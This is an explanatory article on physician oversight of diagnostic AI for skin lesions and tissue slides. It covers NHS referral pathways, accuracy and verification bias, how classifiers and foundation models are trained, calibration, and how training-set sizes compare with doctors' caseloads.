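# Physician oversight of diagnostic AI trained on large medical image datasets

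## How doctors diagnose skin lesions and tissue samples, and what image software adds

Diagnostic image software takes a medical image and estimates which disease is present. In dermatology, the image is a photograph of a mole or other mark on the skin. In pathology, the specialty that examines tissue, it is a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan of stained tissue on a glass slide. Most of these programs are classifiers, which give a score to each diagnosis on a fixed list. Developers train them on hundreds of thousands or even millions of earlier images. Physician oversight is whatever doctors do to keep control of the diagnosis when such a program is in use. For example, a dermatologist might compare a score with her own impression during an examination, or a hospital might monitor the results of a system that sends some patients home without any doctor looking at their images.

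Health systems want the software because referrals have outgrown the supply of specialists. UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies. NICE also reports that in 2021 the English NHS had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 vacant full-time posts, and at least ten hospital trusts had no consultant dermatologist. Urgent referrals have risen by 170% in ten years, according to Skin Health Info, the public website of the British Association of Dermatologists. People with psoriasis and other painful but non-urgent conditions wait longer as a result, since suspected cancers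 go first. Pathology's problems also include rising case volumes and workforce shortages, according to Li's *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes AI as a tool that augments pathologists and does not replace them.

Assurances like Li's are common, and they usually amount to a promise that a doctor keeps the final say. To understand what that final say involves and whether it works, we first need to know what doctors decide without software.

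### From the GP's surgery to the signed report

When a person in England has a mole with an irregular shape and colour, a general practitioner (GP) examines it first and decides whether a specialist should see it urgently. GPs can score pigmented lesions using the weighted 7-point checklist, which Cancer Research UK's *Managing suspected skin cancer* sets out. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour count two points each. A diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation count one point each. The GP should refer urgently if the score is three or more, and this mole scores four. Some GPs also use dermoscopy, in which they examine the lesion through a magnifying lens with controlled lighting to see structures the naked eye cannot. Under Macmillan Cancer Support's *Skin cancer referral guidelines*, a dermoscopic appearance that suggests melanoma,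 the cancer of the pigment cells, is enough by itself for an urgent referral.

After a GP refers a patient with a suspicious mole, a dermatologist decides whether tissue should be taken, and may revise a first impression from photographs after seeing the patient. NHS England's *Implementing a timed skin cancer diagnostic pathway* (2022) describes a case in which a GP refers a patient on 1 October and sends photographs, including dermoscopic ones. A dermatologist reviews them on 4 October (the NHS calls this teledermatology), judges the mole to be an atypical melanocytic lesion, meaning an unusual-looking growth of pigment cells, and asks to see the patient. In the clinic on 10 October, she cannot exclude melanoma, so she arranges to have the whole mole removed. In a companion case, the photographs lead to the same first impression, but the lesion looks benign in person and the patient gets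 the all-clear.

NICE's *Skin cancer* (2016), a quality standard, reserves this specialist assessment for clinicians in a skin cancer team who are trained to diagnose skin malignancy, and calls for dermoscopy of every suspected melanoma. Under NICE's *Melanoma* guideline, the clinic photographs an atypical lesion that does not need removal and compares it with the photograph three months later. NHS England notes that most people on the urgent pathway are told at once that they do not have skin cancer and go home. These patients are diagnosed by the dermatologist's judgement alone, without a laboratory test.

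The removed mole goes to pathology. Under Scottish guidance on Right Decisions, an NHS Scotland website, the laboratory describes and measures the specimen, submits the entire lesion and slices it crosswise at 3 mm intervals. Technicians cut thin sections from the slices and stain them, and a pathologist reads the slides through a microscope or on a screen. Diagnosing from a screen is fairly new; the US regulator first approved a whole-slide imaging system for this in 2017, as Li notes. A single scanned slide can take up 1 to 3 gigabytes. The pathologist decides what the mole was and then signs out the report, which means she finalises it and takes professional responsibility for it. If the report confirms cancer, a doctor tells the patient in person, unless the patient has agreed to another arrangement.

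NHS England aims to give people an answer within 28 days of referral. Since April 2026 the target has been to do this for 80% of them, and NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Times, June 2026* (2026) reports 79.0% across all cancers. For this mole, the official waiting time ends on 10 October, when doctor and patient agree to remove it, although nobody yet knows what it is.

### Where the software can stand

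A classifier can enter this sequence at four points, and the doctor's job differs at each.

The clinician may use the score as advice while she examines the image. NICE describes one such product, Moleanalyzer pro, as a source of additional information for deciding whether to do a biopsy. In this adjunctive use, the output supplements the clinician's own full assessment and is never the sole basis of a diagnosis.

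A doctor can also make her own diagnosis first and then use the software to check it. A pathologist, for example, could wait to sign off on a case until the program has analyzed the same slides and either matched her diagnosis or marked an area for another look. This keeps the software from influencing her first opinion, but it can only add to the time she spends on each case.

Software can also sort the queue before any doctor sees it, moving suspicious cases to the front. A doctor still sees every case, but it arrives with a label or a place in line, and a pathologist who knows that the software ranked a slide low may read it with less suspicion than she otherwise would.

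In autonomous use, the software's result determines the next step for some patients without a clinician reviewing their images. Part of the English NHS already uses one system, DERM, to discharge patients this way.

A program's role in the pathway depends more on the service using it than on the software. DERM's maker offers it with or without a clinician's review of its results, which the NHS calls a second read. The algorithm and the score are the same in both cases, so a hospital that drops the review moves from sorting cases to clearing them without changing the software. DERM then takes over the dermatologist's decision to discharge, the only decision on the pathway that no tissue sample checks. By contrast, NICE's 2015 melanoma guideline recommended against routine use of computer-assisted diagnostic tools on pigmented lesions.

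### What the accuracy figures measure

To measure the accuracy of software in any of these positions, investigators compare its results with a diagnosis they treat as true, called the reference standard. For suspected skin cancer, this is usually a pathologist's reading of a biopsy. When no biopsy has been taken, they use a weaker standard. NICE's committee had doubts about one study of DERM because the reference standard for every lesion without a biopsy was a single dermatologist's opinion. Software that analyses tissue slides poses a different problem, because investigators compare it with pathologists, whose readings usually also supply the reference standard.

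Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that a test flags, and specificity is the share of cases without the disease that it clears. Both describe how the test performs for patients whose true condition is known, but a doctor and patient usually have only the result. To judge how far to trust it, they need the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that do not. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the predictive values depend directly on how common the disease is among the people tested.

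All of these figures depend on the decision threshold, because the classifier returns only a score and someone has to choose the score at which a lesion counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold makes the software catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. Choosing it after seeing the results can make the software look better than it is, so careful investigators fix it beforehand. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* took the threshold that had given 95% sensitivity on an earlier test set and applied it to new patients in New York and New Jersey. The hypothesis was that the software would identify at least 90% of the melanomas.

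### A thousand urgent referrals

Suppose that 1,000 people are urgently referred, each with one lesion, and that 6% have skin cancer, which is NICE's figure. Suppose also that the software has 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the lesion | 57 | 282 | 339 |
| Software clears the lesion | 3 | 658 | 661 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

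Of the 339 people with a flagged lesion, 57 have cancer, a positive predictive value of about 17%. Of the 661 with a cleared lesion, 658 are free of it, so the negative predictive value is about 99.5%. In general, with prevalence standing for the share of people who have the disease:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

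The negative predictive value of 99.5% is high partly because 940 of the 1,000 people had no cancer. Clearing all 1,000 without examining them would give a value of 94%. If the software missed half of all cancers, ten times as many as it does now, and its specificity stayed the same, it would clear 658 people without cancer and 30 with it. Its negative predictive value would fall by only about four percentage points, to 95.6%.

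The 6% figure is close to the national rate but does not hold in every region. In NHS England's *FDS Activity and Performance by End Reason and Suspected Tumour, November 2025* (2026), 3,469 people on the suspected skin cancer pathway were told they had cancer and 58,070 were told they did not, a cancer rate of 5.6%. NHS England's earlier pathway guidance gave an average rate of 7%, with a range from 2% in one regional cancer alliance to 19% in another. At a rate of 19%, the same software would miss nine or ten cancers per thousand people instead of three, and its negative predictive value would fall only to about 98.4%.

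The share of referrals found to be cancer also depends on what counts as cancer. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, found 1,833 skin cancers among 14,500 urgent referrals to two NHS trusts, or 12.6%. Of these, 1,006 were basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer that seldom spreads and is not covered by the NHS waiting-time rules for treatment. Without them, the share is 5.7%, close to the national figure, so much of the apparent disagreement may come from whether basal cell carcinomas are counted.

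Negative predictive value is nonetheless a popular measure. The consultancy Edge Health used it to compare software with dermatologists, for melanoma alone, in a report commissioned by NHS England on AI in skin cancer detection, according to Digital Health's *AI could speed skin cancer diagnosis, finds NHSE report*. Melanoma is much rarer than skin cancer as a whole. If one referral in a hundred were a melanoma, sending every patient home would score 99%. The comparison can still be informative if both sides face the same mix of patients, but comparing how many cancers the software and a dermatologist would each miss in the same people is much harder to misread.

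### The cancers that nobody counts

A clinic would not know about the three missed cancers in the table above, because lesions that a doctor or a program has cleared are seldom biopsied. A melanoma among them is either recorded as a correct clearance or not recorded at all. This is called verification bias. Investigators apply the reference standard mostly to cases that already looked suspicious, so they leave the missed cancers out of the calculation and overestimate sensitivity.

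The figures in *Skin cancer excisions and histopathology outcomes when following a contemporary population‐based cohort* illustrate how counting only excised lesions can distort estimates of diagnostic accuracy. Pathologists examined 138 lesions. Clinicians had thought 61 of them suspicious, of which 37 were cancers, and the other 77 benign, of which 8 were cancers. Sensitivity was therefore 37 out of 45, or 82%, and specificity was 69 out of 93, or 74%. Both figures exclude lesions that stayed on the participants' skin. If those lesions included, purely for illustration, five more cancers, sensitivity would be 37 out of 50, or 74%. The specificity figure is probably too low, because it excludes harmless moles that were correctly left alone.

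PROVE-AI avoided the problem of missing biopsies by enrolling only patients who had already agreed to one for suspected melanoma, so a pathologist diagnosed every lesion. But this meant the study tested the software only on lesions that a dermatologist already found suspicious. The investigators also checked lesions that dermatologists had biopsied in the same period but not enrolled, in case they had left out melanomas that looked benign. The study still could not identify melanomas that a dermatologist had examined but not biopsied.

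Delay can have the same effect as a missing biopsy. Anderson and colleagues suspect that some patients in the NHS data were counted as benign because they were still waiting for a procedure or a laboratory result at the time of the analysis.

The direct remedy is to biopsy a random sample of the people whom the test has cleared. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* recommends considering this at the design stage, because the usual statistical corrections break down when the data contain few false negatives, as they should with a good test. In one of its examples, fewer than 2% of the test-negative participants (97 of 6,745) had their disease status verified. But a biopsy would scar people with no sign of disease, and most of them would reasonably refuse. A less invasive option is to wait for later diagnoses. NICE suggests that services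 track the suspected melanomas they chose not to biopsy and count how many later prove to be melanoma. That takes years, and it works only if the patient comes back and somebody connects the new diagnosis with the earlier all-clear.

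## How a classifier is trained and turned into a recommendation

Most classifiers for medical images are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that turns the pixels of an image into one number for each diagnosis on a list. The result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed in images that doctors have already diagnosed, and a program adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to the doctors'.

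### Training on labelled photographs

In the best-known early example from dermatology, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017), Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues at Stanford University trained a network on 129,450 clinical images and compared its performance with that of dermatologists. They started with Inception v3, a Google network already trained on about 1.28 million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced its last layer, which sorted pictures into those categories, with one for skin diseases, and then retrained every layer on skin images. This reuse, known as transfer learning, works because the edges and textures that distinguish everyday objects also help distinguish lesions.

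One training step starts with a photograph and its label, say "benign mole". The network produces a raw score, z, for each of the K diagnoses on its list. Raw scores can be of any size, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of diagnosis k = exp(z_k) ÷ [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the list has only three entries, and the raw scores are 2.0 for melanoma, 1.0 for a benign mole and 0.1 for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth. Softmax turns these into 66%, 24% and 10%. Melanoma has the highest probability, although the image is labelled a benign mole.

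The cross-entropy loss measures how bad such mistakes are. For n images, with p_i standing for the probability that the network gave to the correct label of image i, it is:

loss = −[log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n]

For the mole, the loss is −log 0.24, or about 1.4. If the network had given the correct label a probability of only 1%, the loss would have been 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

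The program then works backwards through the network and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This is backpropagation. In its simplest form, the update that follows is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

For this photograph, the update raises the score for mole and lowers the other two, melanoma the most. A small learning rate keeps each update small. Esteva and colleagues started at 0.001 and reduced the rate during training. They also randomly rotated, cropped and flipped the photographs, since a mole's orientation doesn't change what it is.

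The network learns whatever patterns in the pixels correlate with the labels. No one programs it to look for irregular borders or any other sign that dermatologists learn to recognize. Dermatologists had labelled many of the Stanford images without a biopsy, so the labels included some of their mistakes.

Developers also choose the list of diagnoses a classifier learns. Dermatologists at Stanford arranged 2,032 diseases in a tree, which an algorithm divided into 757 classes for training. The program calculated the probability of melanoma by adding up the probabilities of its subtypes. It sorted lesions into nine groups with 55.4% accuracy when trained on these classes, compared with 48.9% when trained directly on broad categories.

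### Why tissue slides need another method

A whole-slide image can be larger than 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*, a survey of the field. The Stanford network took images of 299 by 299 pixels. Shrinking a slide to that size would reduce each square of more than 300 by 300 pixels to a single pixel, so the cells would no longer be visible.

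Developers therefore cut the slide into small tiles and run the network on each one. But the pathologist's report gives a diagnosis for the specimen without marking which tiles contain the cancer, and the cancer may occupy less than 1% of the tissue. If developers labelled every tile from a cancer slide "cancer", most of the labels would be wrong. Pathologists can outline the tumours by hand, but that takes too long for thousands of slides.

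Campanella, Hanna and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images*, used multiple-instance learning, which needs only one label per slide. The method relies on the fact that a slide with cancer has at least one cancerous tile and a slide without cancer has none. The program discards the empty background, scores the remaining tiles and picks the most suspicious one on each slide. It then trains the network on that tile using the slide's label, which pushes the tile's predicted probability of cancer towards one on a cancer slide and towards zero on a healthy slide. The program then scores all the tiles again and repeats the process. Over many rounds, the top-scoring tiles on cancer slides are increasingly those that look unlike anything on a healthy slide.

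In its basic form, this method gives the slide the probability of its highest-scoring tile, so a single misread tile can cause a healthy slide to be flagged as suspected cancer. Campanella and colleagues therefore added another network that combines the most suspicious tiles into one result. *Data-efficient and weakly supervised computational pathology on whole-slide images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) instead uses attention, in which the network also learns how much weight to give each tile in the slide's diagnosis.

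Campanella and colleagues found that a network trained with one label per slide lost less performance on slides from another collection than a network trained with outlined tumours. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen slide without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on 270 lymph-node slides with outlined tumours had an AUC of 0.930 on test slides from the same public collection, but only 0.727 on slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre where the team worked. A network trained on the centre's own slides without outlines had an AUC of 0.965 on the centre's slides and 0.899 on the public collection. It had also trained on about 25 times as many slides, too many to outline in practice, so quantity may explain much of the difference.

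Labels taken from hospital records contain errors. When pathologists reviewed the network's mistakes, they found 37 slides whose content did not match the recorded diagnosis. In some cases the laboratory had scanned a slice that contained no tumour.

### Pretraining without diagnoses

Hospitals hold far more images than doctors have labelled for training. Self-supervised learning uses the unlabelled ones by setting the network a task whose answer is already in the image. For example, a program might hide part of a photograph and train the network to predict the missing part. To do this well, the network has to learn regularities in how skin or tissue looks. Developers can then adapt the resulting foundation model to a particular diagnosis with far fewer labels.

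*A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes PanDerm, a foundation model pretrained on about 2.1 million unlabelled skin images, including ordinary photographs, dermoscopic images, crops from whole-body photography and tiles from tissue slides. During pretraining, part of each image was hidden, and PanDerm learned to predict a numerical summary of that part rather than its individual pixels. A second network, built on one trained on images paired with text, supplied the target summary. Once adapted to several diagnostic tasks, PanDerm did as well as its competitors with only 10% to 30% of the labelled images. Retraining only the last layer worked about as well as retraining the whole network.

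In pathology, most foundation models start from tiles. UNI was trained on more than 100 million of them, according to *DS@GT ARC at MEDIQA-CORE-Task-1 2026* (2026), a paper on classifying brain tumours. Prov-GigaPath adds a second network that processes all the tiles from a slide together. Sevim, Hajar and Sonawane (2026) report in an overview of digital pathology that Virchow, trained on nearly 1.5 million slides, detected 16 types of cancer with an AUC of 0.95.

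TITAN also uses text. CAP Today's *Assessment of a multimodal whole slide foundation model for pathology* (2026) describes its three stages of training. The model first learned from large image regions alone, then from regions paired with captions written by another AI model, and finally from whole slides paired with pathologists' reports. It can therefore find slides that match a written description, and it did particularly well on rare diseases, for which few labelled slides exist.

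Newer models have followed quickly. *Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), a review from the Mayo Clinic, puts Virchow2, H-Optimus-1 and the image-and-text model CONCH at the top of recent benchmarks. It also concludes that the variety of organs and cancers in the training images often matters more than the number of images. *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues, July 2026) presents versions of GigaPath and GigaTIME designed for efficiency.

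A foundation model usually only turns an image into a list of numbers. To get a diagnosis from those numbers, someone has to train a classifier on labelled cases. Two products built on the same foundation model may therefore share its weaknesses, even if their makers never worked together.

### From a probability to a piece of advice

Suppose the finished classifier gives a lesion an 8% probability of melanoma. Whether that means "remove it" or "leave it" depends on how much worse a missed melanoma is than an unnecessary biopsy. Call the harm of a missed melanoma M and the harm of an unnecessary biopsy B, and let p be the probability of melanoma. Leaving the lesion alone has an expected harm of p × M, while removing it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × B. Removal is the better choice when:

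p > B ÷ (B + M)

If a missed melanoma is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold for biopsy is 1 in 20, or 5%, and this lesion should be biopsied. If it is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and the lesion can be left alone.

The formula requires a true probability and numerical values for the harms. A developer can avoid needing either by choosing a target sensitivity and finding the score threshold that achieves it on earlier cases, as in the PROVE-AI study, which used a target of 95%. This choice still trades missed cancers against false alarms, but the developer doesn't have to state how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

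Campanella and colleagues set the target sensitivity at 100%. They reasoned that a team of pathologists with additional stains and molecular tests can be assumed to miss nothing, so the software should match that and be judged by its false alarms. On their 1,784 prostate test slides, this would have let pathologists skip more than 75% of the slides without missing a patient with cancer. But the same threshold may well miss a cancer in another set of that size.

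When there are more than two possible diagnoses, developers also need a rule for choosing which one to report. Suppose the software gives a lesion a 70% probability of being a benign mole, 17% seborrhoeic keratosis, 8% melanoma and 5% basal cell carcinoma. A rule that reports the most probable diagnosis returns "benign mole", while a rule that reports the most severe diagnosis with a probability of at least 5% returns "melanoma". The second rule resembles the dermatologist's decision to remove a mole because she could not exclude melanoma. But a GP who assumes the software reports the most probable diagnosis will be misled, because it gave melanoma a probability of only 8%.

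### What the clinician sees

The simplest display is a label, such as "suspicious" or the name of a disease, but it does not show how close the case was to the threshold. Probabilities show this, and in one of PanDerm's reader studies clinicians received them for several diagnoses while classifying pigmented lesions into seven types.

For tissue slides, the software can produce a heatmap by colouring each tile according to its probability of cancer. It can also mark only the location of the most suspicious tile. A pathologist can enlarge that spot and judge the cells herself, which she couldn't do if the software gave her only a probability, such as 8%.

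Heatmaps for skin photographs are often saliency maps, like those Esteva and colleagues made, which mark the pixels where a small change would alter the loss the most. Such a map shows which parts of the picture influenced the calculation but not why. A bright patch over a mole would look much the same whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, and it may make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

### Where the scores go wrong

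Softmax probabilities always add up to one, even when the true diagnosis is not on the list. If the developers left out a rare tumour, the classifier will still rank one of the listed diagnoses as the most probable for an image of it. Yan and colleagues evaluated PanDerm on about 200 skin conditions, while dermatologists recognise more than 1,000. In the comparison with dermatologists, the Stanford team made the task easier for its network by counting only diagnoses in the lesion's family, because the testers already knew whether each lesion came from pigment cells or from the surface layer of the skin.

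A program that looks for one disease has the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Campanella and colleagues trained one of their networks to find basal cell carcinoma, and it also flagged some squamous cell carcinomas, another skin cancer. These counted as false positives. A slide with squamous cell carcinoma that the network did not flag therefore counted as correct, and a pathologist who skipped the unflagged slides would have missed the cancer.

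Poor images are another source of error. Esteva and colleagues removed blurry and distant photographs from their test sets, so their results apply to good photographs. Scanned slides can also be faulty. In a trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering, summarised in CAP Today, staff ran 347 slides through 16 scanners from seven manufacturers, and between 8% and 61% of the slides in each run had faults such as blur or missing tissue. In Campanella and colleagues' tests, the network missed a small cluster of cancer cells in a slightly out-of-focus image of a lymph node.

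A classifier can be less accurate on images from unfamiliar equipment, even when the images are good. Campanella and colleagues trained their prostate network on scans from a Leica machine. When they rescanned 1,274 of the test slides on a Philips machine, the images differed in brightness, contrast and sharpness, and the AUC fell by three percentage points. On more than 12,000 slides that other hospitals had cut and stained, the AUC fell by about six points, mostly because of more false alarms. Hospitals send such slides for a second opinion because they are difficult, so staining probably accounts for only part of that drop. A hospital that replaces its scanner should recheck the classifier's threshold, since the new images may produce higher or lower scores.

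Shortcuts are harder to notice. Training rewards any pattern that correlates with the label, whether or not it relates to disease. If dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside the lesions that worry them, or circle them in ink, a network can reduce its loss by responding to the ruler or the ink. It will then score well on test photographs from the same clinic, where rulers also appear beside the worrying lesions, but miss a melanoma that a GP photographs without one. *Pathology Foundation Models* warns of the same problem in public slide collections, where a model can rely on pen marks and staining differences between hospitals instead of biology.

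Testing the classifier on images from elsewhere can expose a shortcut, and so can covering the ruler to see whether the score changes. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence the score, sometimes help too. In the nine that Esteva and colleagues published, those pixels were mostly on the lesions, but nine images are too few to rule out a shortcut that affects only a few photographs in a hundred.

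### When 90% does not mean 90%

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of 100 lesions that each receive an 80% probability of being benign, about 80 should turn out to be benign. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks often fail this test. To measure the failure, they sorted predictions into groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers:

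expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of predictions in the group × gap between confidence and accuracy)

On a standard set of everyday pictures, a small network of an older design had confidence that roughly matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues trace this overconfidence to the loss. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by raising its probabilities towards 100%, and the overconfidence carries over to new images.

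The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before softmax. In the example with three diagnoses, T = 2 would change 66%, 24% and 10% to 50%, 30% and 19%. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the diagnoses does not change. Developers choose T on a separate set of labelled images, so the correction works only as long as new patients resemble those in that set. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the images moved away from the training data.

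A change in how common the disease is can ruin a classifier's calibration even if every photograph is perfect. Suppose developers train and calibrate a classifier on images in which half the lesions are melanomas, and it gives one lesion a 90% probability of melanoma. In a clinic where one lesion in a hundred is a melanoma, the correct probability for an identical-looking lesion is about 8%. A doctor who sees "90%" therefore needs to know which patients that figure applies to.

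### General-purpose models

Patients and doctors can now upload a photograph to a chatbot, so researchers have begun to test general-purpose multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words. These models are not limited to a fixed list of diagnoses, but they do not give a probability for each disease unless the user asks for one.

In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 78 cases that members of the public had photographed, many of them rashes and infections. Three dermatologists had assessed every case. Each comparison measured the models and one dermatologist against the other two dermatologists. The best model, Gemini, matched the joint first choice of those two in 29.1% of comparisons, and the third dermatologist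 matched it in 28.6%. On a looser measure, which required only some overlap between the lists of diagnoses, the dermatologist scored 74.4% and Gemini 68.4%.

No biopsy settled who was right, so these figures measure agreement between opinions, and the dermatologists themselves seldom agreed. Dolphin and Knowles could use only cases where they could reconstruct which dermatologist had given which diagnosis, and these were harder than average. They also left out the most expensive models, so better results may already be possible.

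When asked to rate their certainty from one to five, the models were overconfident, and their ratings barely changed with the difficulty of the case, so a clinic could not safely use the ratings to decide which cases need a doctor. Adding details such as age, symptoms and the site of the problem improved Claude's results on all four measures of agreement but worsened Gemini's on all four.

A Yale evaluation, *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), was less favourable. On public test images, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then about a year old, included the correct diagnosis among its first three in 42.25% of cases, compared with 26.55% for the best model with publicly available weights. On real dermatology consultations, adding the referring clinician's request improved every model's results, with GPT-4.1 reaching 38.93%. However, incomplete or wrong information in the request changed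 the answers considerably. The Yale team concluded that benchmark results substantially overstate how well such models would do in a clinic.

Dolphin and Knowles did not run a specialised classifier on their cases, so their results cannot show which kind of model is better. Yan and colleagues compared PanDerm with BiomedGPT, a general model for biomedical images and text, and report that PanDerm's AUC for detecting melanoma was 20.9% higher. However, Yan's team built PanDerm, and BiomedGPT is older than the chatbots in the 2026 studies. Sevim and colleagues discourage pathologists from using ChatGPT and Gemini for diagnosis because these models were not trained on rich pathology data, perform poorly at the task and put patients' privacy at risk. They note that pathologists widely use both models for administration and teaching.

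## How training sets compare with a doctor's experience

A classifier may train on more skin photographs than a dermatologist examines in many years of practice, but whether that makes it more experienced depends on whether experience is counted in cases or images. A doctor may remember one patient with one mole as a single case, while a training set may contain several images of that mole. A single tissue slide can supply hundreds of images.

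### What the collections contain

The Stanford network, PanDerm and the slide model Virchow all trained on large collections. Two other programs help show how much such collections differ. A network for sorting dermatology referrals in São Paulo learned from photographs that health technicians took with Samsung phones, according to *Accuracy of Deep Neural Network in Triaging Common Skin Diseases*. Paige Prostate points pathologists to a suspicious spot on a prostate biopsy slide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes the program's training data in *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Paige Prostate* (2021), and Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reproduces that text.

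| Program | Images | Diagnoses | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford network | 129,450 photographs, including 1,942 for testing | 2,032 diseases in 757 training classes | Dermatologists, with a biopsy for some images |
| São Paulo network | 140,446 photographs of 57,568 lesions | 210 diagnostic codes in 17 groups | 13 dermatologists, from photographs and a brief history |
| PanDerm (pretraining) | 2,149,706 images of four kinds | None | None |
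| Paige Prostate | 33,543 slide images | Cancer or benign | Pathologists' reports |
| Virchow (pretraining) | Nearly 1.5 million slides | None | None |

PanDerm's total is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Yan and colleagues count 384,441 dermoscopic images and 460,328 ordinary clinical photographs, together less than 40% of the collection. The rest are small crops from whole-body photography and tiles from tissue slides. A study of 193 Australians recruited from the electoral roll supplied 405,856 of the crops, and 475 slides supplied 377,764 of the tiles. Those 193 people and 475 slides account for more than a third of the two million images.

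The crops from the Australian study work out at about 2,100 per person. Yan and colleagues put the average at about 500 per person, so the cameras probably recorded the same marks on several visits. Another part of the collection is much closer to what a dermatologist would call experience. More than 150 clinics in Australia and New Zealand gathered its more than 600,000 images over 15 years, and most are paired dermoscopic and clinical photographs.

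The Stanford photographs include several views of the same lesion and similar lesions on the same person. Esteva and colleagues kept each of these groups entirely in either the training set or the validation set, to avoid testing the network on lesions it had already seen. Only 3,374 of their images were dermoscopic. The São Paulo photographs averaged about 2.4 per lesion.

Newer programs do not always train on more images. The Mayo Clinic has tested DEXI, a program that scores skin lesions. HealthDay's *AI Tool Trained on Dermoscopy Images Helps ID Skin Cancer* (2026) reports that DEXI was trained on more than 66,000 annotated dermoscopic images. That is about half the size of Stanford's collection nine years earlier, although DEXI's set contains far more dermoscopic images.

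### How many cases a doctor sees in a career

In 2017 the physician and author Siddhartha Mukherjee wrote in *The New Yorker* that a dermatologist sees about 200,000 cases in a lifetime. By that measure, Stanford's 129,450 images are worth about two-thirds of a career. A simple product shows what the figure requires:

cases in a career = cases per day × working days per year × years in practice

A dermatologist who worked 220 days a year for 30 years would have to see about 30 patients every working day to reach 200,000, with no days set aside for teaching, research or administration.

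Workload figures from the NHS and São Paulo suggest a lower total. NICE's figures of 1.2 million referrals a year and 659 consultants work out to about 1,800 referrals per consultant a year. That may be too high, because the referrals cover the whole UK but the consultants only England, and other doctors see some of the patients. But it leaves out follow-up visits, which would raise the total. In São Paulo, 13 dermatologists diagnosed 57,568 lesions that technicians had photographed over about 14 months. If they shared the work equally and kept pace with the photography, each diagnosed about 3,800 lesions a year.

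| Basis of the estimate | Per year | In 30 years | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS referrals | 1,800 referrals | 55,000 | Consultants share all referrals equally |
| São Paulo photographs | 3,800 lesions | 114,000 | Equal shares, no backlog |
| Busy dermatology clinic | 6,600 visits | 198,000 | 30 patients a day, 220 days a year |
| Pathologist | 22,000 slides | 660,000 | 100 slides a day, 220 days a year |

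Mukherjee's figure is possible for a dermatologist with a very busy clinic, but it looks high for a typical dermatologist. Many visits would be repeats, and many would be for acne, eczema or psoriasis, so the number of suspicious moles a dermatologist assesses in a career must be much smaller.

The result changes if each mark a doctor sees on a patient's skin is counted like one of PanDerm's images. A dermatologist who examined the whole skin of ten people a day, each with 500 visible marks, would see 5,000 marks a day and 1.1 million a year. She would pass PanDerm's total in just under two years. She would only glance at most of the marks, but most of PanDerm's images had no labels either.

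The units are more comparable for tissue slides. At the assumed rate of 100 slides a day, a pathologist would read more than Paige Prostate's 33,543 training slides in about 18 months. To match Virchow's training set, she would have to read about 227 slides every working day for 30 years, so the largest slide collections probably exceed what one person can read.

### What each side learns from a case

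A network goes over the same images many times. Yan and colleagues' program went through the collection 500 times in a little over five days on four processors, for a total of more than a billion image presentations. Esteva and colleagues expanded their training set by a factor of 720 by rotating, cropping and flipping the photographs. Repeated passes and altered copies help the network learn more from each image, but they add no new patients.

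A doctor can learn more from a single visit with a patient than a photograph shows. She can feel whether a lesion is firm, ask when it started to grow and look at the skin around it. She also starts with rules that other doctors have worked out. A student who reads that a certain pattern suggests melanoma can look for it on the next patient, while a classifier has to infer the pattern from labelled examples.

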